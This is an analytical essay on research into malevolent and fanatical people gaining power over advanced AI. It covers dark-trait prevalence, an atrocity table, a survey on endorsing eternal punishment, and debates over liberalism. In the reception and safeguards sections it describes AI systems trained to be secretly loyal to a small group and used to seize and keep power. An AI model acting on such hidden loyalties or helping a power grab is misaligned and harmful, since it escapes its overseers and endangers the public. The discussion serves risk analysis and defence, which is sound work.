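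Genetic selection would face serious practical problems. Genetic scores are still weak predictors of personality, so many people with extreme traits would fall below the cut-off. Selection would also be difficult because many of the genetic effects may depend on particular combinations of genes. One reader doubted that Hitler, Stalin or Mao would have been in the top 1%.

The moral and political dangers are greater. People have committed atrocities in pursuit of a "better" kind of human, and a totalitarian state could select against independence by labelling it "antisocial tendencies". Some narcissism or Machiavellianism may also be useful in certain jobs. Althaus and Baumann conclude that it would be premature to campaign publicly for selection against malevolence. That caution is sensible, but it is in some tension with their suggestion that greater social acceptance of screening would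 help.

### The 2024 follow-up

Althaus returned to the subject with Chi Nguyen and Clare Harris in "What is malevolence? On the nature, measurement, and distribution of dark traits", published on 23 October 2024. Nguyen had started the project in late 2020 and then moved on to other topics, and Althaus resumed it in mid-2023. Some of the three had become interested in malevolence partly through personal experience with highly narcissistic and Machiavellian people in effective altruism.

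They define malevolence more broadly, as a tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or fail to value it. This includes vengefulness and spite (harming others even when it also harms oneself). They also warn that people with dark traits can hold sincere moral beliefs. Devotion to a good cause is therefore weak evidence of good character. Stalin, for instance, repeatedly risked prison for communism before he came to power.

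The main addition is a set of figures on how common these traits are.

| What the researchers measured | Group | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy, all tests combined | 11,497 adults in Western countries | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy, on the standard checklist | General adult population | 1.2% |
| Psychopathy, all tests combined | Managers, executives and some other professionals | 12.9% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, looser criteria | 43,093 US adults | 6.2% |
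| Narcissistic personality disorder, strict criteria | The same US adults | 1.0% |
| Would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them | Over 37,000 people in more than 30 countries | 16.7% |
| Would take a punch so that someone they disliked got two | The same international sample | 21.1% |
| Dark factor score of at least 4 out of 5 | Visitors to a personality-test website | About 3% |

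Estimates of how common narcissistic personality disorder is depend heavily on the diagnostic criteria. The looser criteria required at least one symptom to cause problems in a person's life. The strict criteria required every symptom counted towards the diagnosis to cause problems, and the rate fell by more than four fifths. Neither rate is ideal for this purpose, because narcissists whose symptoms cause them no trouble may have the best chance of gaining power.

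The survey answers also call for caution. People who agree that they would like to make someone suffer may be thinking of a person who abused them, and saying so is very different from doing it. But people often hide unattractive traits, so some of the true rates could be higher. The website's visitors also chose to take a test about their dark side, so they are a poor sample of the public.

The essay's argument depends more on how common dark traits are among powerful people than among people in general. In one study, candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of the dark factor. That is a large gap, but politicians and students differ in many other ways. There is still little direct evidence about the people who run governments or AI companies.

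### Objections and replies

The word "malevolent" could do harm. Some readers worried about witch hunts, and one suggested a milder label, such as "potentially too risky to be in a position of great power". People who expect permanent disgrace have a strong reason to avoid a test or block its use. Althaus, Nguyen and Harris agree that demonising people is unkind, and add that it makes malevolence harder to spot, because observers become reluctant to consider that someone might have these traits and people hide their own flaws. They think one can feel compassion for someone while keeping him out of power.

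One of the 2020 essay's authors shared the worry about witch hunts. He knew several people with some Machiavellian and narcissistic traits and would still gladly give them more influence, because he believed they used those traits for good. He added that a supporter of Mao might once have said the same.

Governments could also use these tests against their opponents. Althaus and Baumann raised this danger, and one of them later told a reader in a reply that better science should make false accusations harder. That seems right where independent experts can check the results, but a dictator can choose the experts. The tests would therefore be safest in countries with strong institutions, though those countries probably need them least.

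Others think the real problem is the system that rewards ruthless people. One of the 2020 authors replied that structural reforms seemed more promising overall, but that not everyone is well placed to work on them. A movement that excludes narcissistic leaders may also lose to one that accepts them, if such leaders really are better at attracting followers. A rule that binds every competitor would avoid this, which is another reason to prefer general limits on power.

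### Reception

The 2020 essay was popular on the EA Forum, where it has 352 points and 96 comments. The follow-up has 109 points and 6 comments. The forum's entry *Risks from malevolent actors* calls the first essay "pioneering" and treats malevolence as a factor that worsens many other risks rather than as a separate risk.

80,000 Hours, an effective altruism organisation that gives career advice, has become less enthusiastic about this problem. In 2022 it rated the problem a "potential highest priority area", but in its current profile, *Risks from malevolent actors*, it rates it only "sometimes recommended". 80,000 Hours accepts that the work could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but it knows of fewer high-impact opportunities than in its top problems and thinks the size of the problem is unclear.

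In June 2025, 80,000 Hours added a closely related problem, AI-enabled power grabs, near the top of its list (*Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems*, 2025). It worries that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power and keep it, perhaps by training AI systems to be secretly loyal to them. By July 2026, 80,000 Hours listed "extreme power concentration" among its core problems, but it did not list malevolent actors there or among its emerging priorities.

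The change makes practical sense because safeguards against power grabs do not require anyone to judge a leader's character, and they would also stop well-meaning people from taking too much power. But they might fail, and then the character of whoever took control would matter a great deal. The lower rating is weak evidence against the original argument, because the profile is only a few paragraphs long and relies mainly on the 2020 essay.

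## Ideological fanaticism and the values of those who control AI

Much AI safety research is aimed at making AI systems do what their owners want. Althaus thinks this research could succeed and the outcome could still be terrible, because some owners may want terrible things. He made this argument in a short post about malevolence and fanaticism, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. He later wrote about fanaticism at much greater length with Clare Harris and others in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (2026).

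### Obedient AI and bad values

Althaus half-jokingly calls bad human values "human misalignment". Many people hope that such values would improve with time and thought. One proposal is a long reflection, a period in which humanity would work out its values before taking irreversible steps, such as settling other star systems. People could use it to learn more, hear objections and change their minds.

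Althaus worries most about two groups who might not change, malevolent people and fanatics. He had written with Baumann about the dark traits of malevolent people. Some of these people dislike their cruel urges and would remove them if they could, but others regard empathy as weakness. Fanatics' ideologies usually forbid doubt and treat anyone who questions them as evil.

People in both groups may also have a terminal preference for suffering, meaning that they want it for its own sake. A sadist enjoys other people's pain, and a fanatic may believe that sinners or traitors deserve it. With advanced AI, either could cause a great deal of suffering.

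One commenter replied that ordinary selfishness could also cause enormous harm, as it does in factory farming. For example, the most efficient way to control AI systems might involve hurting them. Althaus agreed, and said he probably worries about such by-products more than most people who work on s-risks. But a selfish person might accept payment to use a slightly less efficient method that causes much less suffering, while someone who wants the suffering itself is much harder to bargain with.

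### Three features of fanaticism

Althaus, Harris and colleagues define ideological fanaticism by three features:

- absolute certainty about facts and morals, often based on a holy book, party or leader that supposedly cannot be wrong
- a division of humanity into a sacred "us" and an irredeemably evil "them"
- willingness to use any means, including brutal violence

Each feature comes in degrees, and the most dangerous people show all three. A Nazi who weighed evidence might change his mind, and someone who hates a group but rejects violence is less of a threat to it. Strong moral convictions alone don't make someone a fanatic. Martin Luther King Jr. held radical views for his time, but he was open to evidence, built coalitions and opposed violence.

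Many earlier writers on these risks focused on totalitarianism, in which the state controls almost all of public and private life. Althaus, Harris and colleagues prefer to study the fanatical mindset, partly because fanatics often create totalitarian systems. Lenin called for "a desperate, bloody war of extermination" in 1906, eleven years before he took power. The researchers also think a small group with superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might do vast harm without controlling a state.

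The historical reason is weaker than the one about AI. Many people with fanatical views never get close to power, so institutions still matter a lot. The point about AI is more distinctive because most political safeguards depend on a would-be tyrant needing soldiers and officials, who can refuse to obey.

### The worst atrocities since 1800

The essay's historical evidence is a table of the ten deadliest atrocities since 1800. Althaus, Harris and colleagues judge that fanaticism was a major driver of eight, including the Taiping Rebellion in China and the mass killings under Stalin and Mao. They attribute the other two mainly to greed (King Leopold's Congo) and competition between great powers (the First World War).

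They drew the ten worst events from 116 that each killed more than 100,000 people. The ten account for 181 million of the 266 million total deaths, or 68%. Several choices affected which events made the list.

| Choice | Effect |
|---|---|
| Start in 1800 | Leaves out most deaths from the Atlantic and Arab slave trades, which each killed over 15 million people |
| Count only intentional mass killing | Leaves out the famines in British India (25–30 million deaths) and Mao's Great Leap Forward (about 30 million) |
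| Include disease and starvation in three 19th-century cases | Roughly doubles the tolls of the Taiping Rebellion and the Dungan Revolt |
| Split the Second World War into three entries | Turns one fanatical entry into three |
| Rank by absolute numbers | Keeps out the Napoleonic Wars, which would probably reduce the eight to seven after adjusting for world population |

The main result holds under most of these choices. The Second World War, the Taiping Rebellion and the killings under Stalin and Mao together almost certainly account for more than 100 million deaths, and fanatics were central to all four.

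The coding is a bigger weakness. An atrocity counts as fanatical if the authors, who say they are not historians, think fanaticism was one of its few most important causes. Other causes might meet this test just as often, since the authors find power-seeking in essentially every atrocity. The table therefore shows that fanaticism is common in the worst mass killings, but not that it matters more than struggles for power.

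One reader made a similar point about the Mongols, who killed on a huge scale to build an empire but tolerated many religions. He thought the underlying danger was that some groups are far more powerful than others. One of the essay's authors replied that Genghis Khan came to believe he had a divine right to rule, and that a pure conqueror would have no reason to make anyone suffer forever. The second reply is better because the essay is mainly about the worst possible futures.

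### Why count only intentional killings?

Someone told Althaus privately that it was circular to select intentional killings and then find fanaticism behind them. He replied that people also kill deliberately for strategic advantage, resources or personal glory, and that in two of the table's cases, fanaticism was not a main driver. He also thought including famines would not change the picture much, since ideological zeal drove the Great Leap Forward too.

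He uses this filter because intentional killings reveal terminal preferences, or what people want for its own sake. Advanced technology could end deaths from hunger and disease, and the future would then depend more and more on the terminal preferences of powerful people. But intentional killing is an imperfect guide to these preferences. A dictator who murders his rivals may only want to stay in power, so the death tolls probably overstate how much the killers valued killing itself.

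Another reader asked why a desire to kill an enemy group should affect the long-term future more than a desire to preserve wild nature. By his estimate, the suffering of wild animals is already between a thousand and 10^15 times worse than any ideological atrocity. Althaus agreed that the problem could persist and that this was a serious concern. But he argued that people who love nature don't want animals to suffer, so they might accept a way to keep the ecosystems and remove the pain, especially if offered something in return, whereas fanatics would refuse such a deal.

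That reply works only if someone cares enough about wild animals to make the offer. If nobody does, settlers could spread wild animals and their suffering to other planets without any ill will.

### Why fanatics might never change course

Althaus, Harris and colleagues don't expect fanatics to take over the world. They count only three authoritarian governments as clearly fanatical, those of Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. These countries together have about 2% of the world's population and 0.5% of its economic output. Fanatics also tend to make bad allies and reject useful evidence.

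A regime that controlled even 1% of the reachable universe could cause astronomical suffering. In an earlier comment, Althaus discussed an article in which Stephen Clare of 80,000 Hours put the chance of a totalitarian regime controlling the whole world indefinitely at about 1 in 30,000. Althaus thought it considerably more likely, perhaps more than 1%, that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would permanently control a significant part of the universe and cause vast suffering there. He said he had not thought much about the numbers.

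Protests have rarely brought down the worst regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign armies removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. With advanced AI, a regime could watch everyone and crush any resistance, and its ruler might never die, a risk already raised in the 2020 essay. Other countries might be unable to intervene without unacceptable losses, as with nuclear-armed North Korea today, or might not care enough to try.

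Compromise with fanatics would also be difficult. Someone who values only pleasure and someone who values only wisdom could agree to build a society with plenty of both. No such bargain could satisfy a committed Nazi, because Nazi ideology required the elimination of the Jews. Fanatics often treat their central values as sacred, so they see any concession as a betrayal. Their threats are also easier to believe than their promises, which makes agreements harder to reach and war more likely.

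Ideological fanaticism creates a problem for the long reflection. Giving everyone an equal say seems fair, but fanatics might use theirs to prevent further reflection. Excluding them would require someone to decide who counts as a fanatic, and a ruler could easily abuse that power. Althaus, Harris and colleagues don't solve this problem, but they point out that people could take part in discussions without having unlimited power over the outcome.

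A more sophisticated AI might do what its owner would want after learning more and thinking longer, an approach called preference idealisation. Althaus, Harris and colleagues doubt that this would reliably reform a fanatic. They imagine that in 2040 the leader of a theocratic state, who has overseen the torture and execution of thousands, obtains superintelligent AI. To correct him, the AI would have to persuade him that his life's work was a series of pointless atrocities. If he would rather become more devout than better informed, an AI that served his deepest wishes might instead change the world to match his beliefs.

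The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed an early version of preference idealisation, was more hopeful. He suggested that terrorists wise enough to build such an AI might also be humble enough to include everyone's values. But Althaus, Harris and colleagues point out that terrorists could steal the technology without acquiring the wisdom.

Much depends on how the AI idealises someone's preferences. The leader might change if the AI first made him understand the evidence against his beliefs, but probably not if it started from his wish to stay faithful. An AI could instead follow a fixed set of principles, but fanatics might be the ones who choose them.

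### A survey on eternal punishment

Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even if their suffering does no further good. Most people hold it to some degree, but usually only for serious crimes and limited punishments. Althaus wanted to know how many people would go much further. In a pilot, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish sinners.

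For the larger survey, Althaus, Harris and colleagues recruited 3,082 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Turkey, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, but analysed responses from only 1,084 (35%). To be included, participants had to pass two attention checks, say that they had answered honestly and give a plausible age. The team also excluded people whose answers were clearly inconsistent, for example if the percentages of humanity they said deserved extremely happy lives and unbearable pain forever totalled more than 110%.

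Participants counted as "consistent and concerning" only if they agreed with a statement in favour of creating eternal punishment, chose "forever" as the right length of unbearable pain for the most evil people, and said that at least 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) deserved it.

| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell didn't exist, we should create it | 11–14% | 19–25% |
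| We should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

China is in the higher group even though most Chinese people are atheist or agnostic, which suggests that such views do not require belief in a religious hell.

Without the three-answer requirement, the numbers are much higher. In China, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 51–57% of participants agreed with the hell statement. In Pakistan, the share fell from 51% to 25% when the team also required the "forever" answer, and to 10.5% when it added the 1% requirement. Many people apparently agreed with a harsh statement without holding the view it described.

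The filters make the results more credible but harder to generalise. Only 13% of the Pakistani sample passed the initial checks, and those who did may differ from other Pakistanis in education, patience or experience with surveys. Comparisons between countries are therefore weak. The makeup of the sample also depended on where participants were recruited. Among Americans, 39% of those recruited through one online platform were atheist or agnostic, compared with about 14% of those recruited through another.

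Requiring three matching answers filters out most people who click at random, but not those who habitually choose the most extreme option. A more strictly screened sample of 748 people gave similar but somewhat less punitive results. Support for creating hell also correlated modestly with sadism and fanatical attitudes (about 0.25 to 0.37, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

The survey is decent evidence that a noticeable minority will endorse eternal torture on a questionnaire, but much weaker evidence that they would carry it out. Althaus, Harris and colleagues accept this, but warn that a powerful AI could make carrying out a wish almost as easy as stating it. They also stress that most believers would regard a man-made hell as blasphemy, and say they know of no serious theologian who has proposed one.

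### Proposed safeguards

Althaus, Harris and colleagues recommend political measures such as protecting democracy, reducing polarisation and easing tensions between the United States and China. They favour proportional representation, for instance, because parties that need coalition partners have less reason to demonise one another. But they consider none of the political measures exceptionally promising, partly because many people already work on them.

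They are more hopeful about measures aimed at AI:

- **Access:** restrict fanatical regimes' supply of advanced chips, and protect AI models from theft.
- **Coups:** train AI systems not to help anyone seize power, and check them for secret loyalties.
- **Character:** train AI systems to be wise and compassionate, and test them for fanatical traits before release.
- **Reasoning:** use AI to help people judge evidence, since conversations with a chatbot have already produced lasting reductions in belief in conspiracy theories.
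- **Governance:** agree on a founding charter for the era after advanced AI that bans deliberately inflicting extreme, involuntary suffering on any sentient being.

Screening people for dangerous traits was central to the 2020 essay on malevolence, but Althaus, Harris and colleagues have since reduced it to a footnote. They now call most existing measures of malevolent traits almost useless. They think cheat-proof tests would take too long to develop, and that most companies and governments would not use them anyway.

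Some of the proposals conflict. Restricting China's access to chips may help democracies stay ahead in AI, but it could worsen relations between China and the United States. An American lead would not guarantee democratic control. One reader argued that if an American company built superintelligent AI first, its chief executive or board would control it by default. Preventing coups therefore looks especially valuable, because it would help whichever country is ahead.

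### The dispute over liberalism

Althaus, Harris and colleagues also want to promote classical liberalism, which for them includes individual rights, open debate, the rule of law and the separation of powers. A doctoral student in sociology from Indonesia replied that dangerous ideas can also look neutral and reasonable. The student cited the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who argued that reason can become a tool of domination when people use it only for calculation and control.

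Althaus answered that the Nazis had rejected reason in favour of blood, instinct and the leader's will. They ran trains efficiently, he said, but that is very different from caring about truth. The student clarified that the theory concerns a tension within modern societies, which can keep their technical skill while losing moral reflection. Althaus agreed that this happens, but thought it happens when societies abandon Enlightenment values.

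The student also raised the anti-communist massacres of 1965–66 in Indonesia, which killed between 500,000 and a million people with Western encouragement and intelligence support. Althaus said the United States bore substantial responsibility for these and other Cold War atrocities. He blamed fanatical anti-communism and said that liberal democracies had failed to live up to their own principles.

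Other readers thought this excused his own side, since communists can also say that Stalin betrayed communism. Althaus replied that American officials had to hide their actions from Congress and the public, and that the government later declassified documents about them. Marxist-Leninist parties, he argued, by contrast concentrate power and suppress their enemies by design.

Althaus is probably right that courts, elections and a free press make a country more likely to admit its crimes and stop them. But this correction can come very late for the victims. Suharto, who came to power after the massacres, ruled Indonesia for 32 years. Althaus's reply also fits poorly with the essay's claim that fanaticism and democratic principles are structurally incompatible, because by his own account fanatics helped shape a democracy's foreign policy.

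The essay attributes less than 3% of deaths from mass violence since 1800 to democracies. This excludes the famines in British India because nobody planned them, although one reader noted that officials had used classical liberal ideas to justify withholding relief. A count by type of regime may also assign killings to the government that carried them out, even when a democracy supported that government. If these deaths were counted against them, liberal democracies would very likely still account for far fewer deaths than totalitarian states, but the difference would be smaller than the 3% figure suggests.
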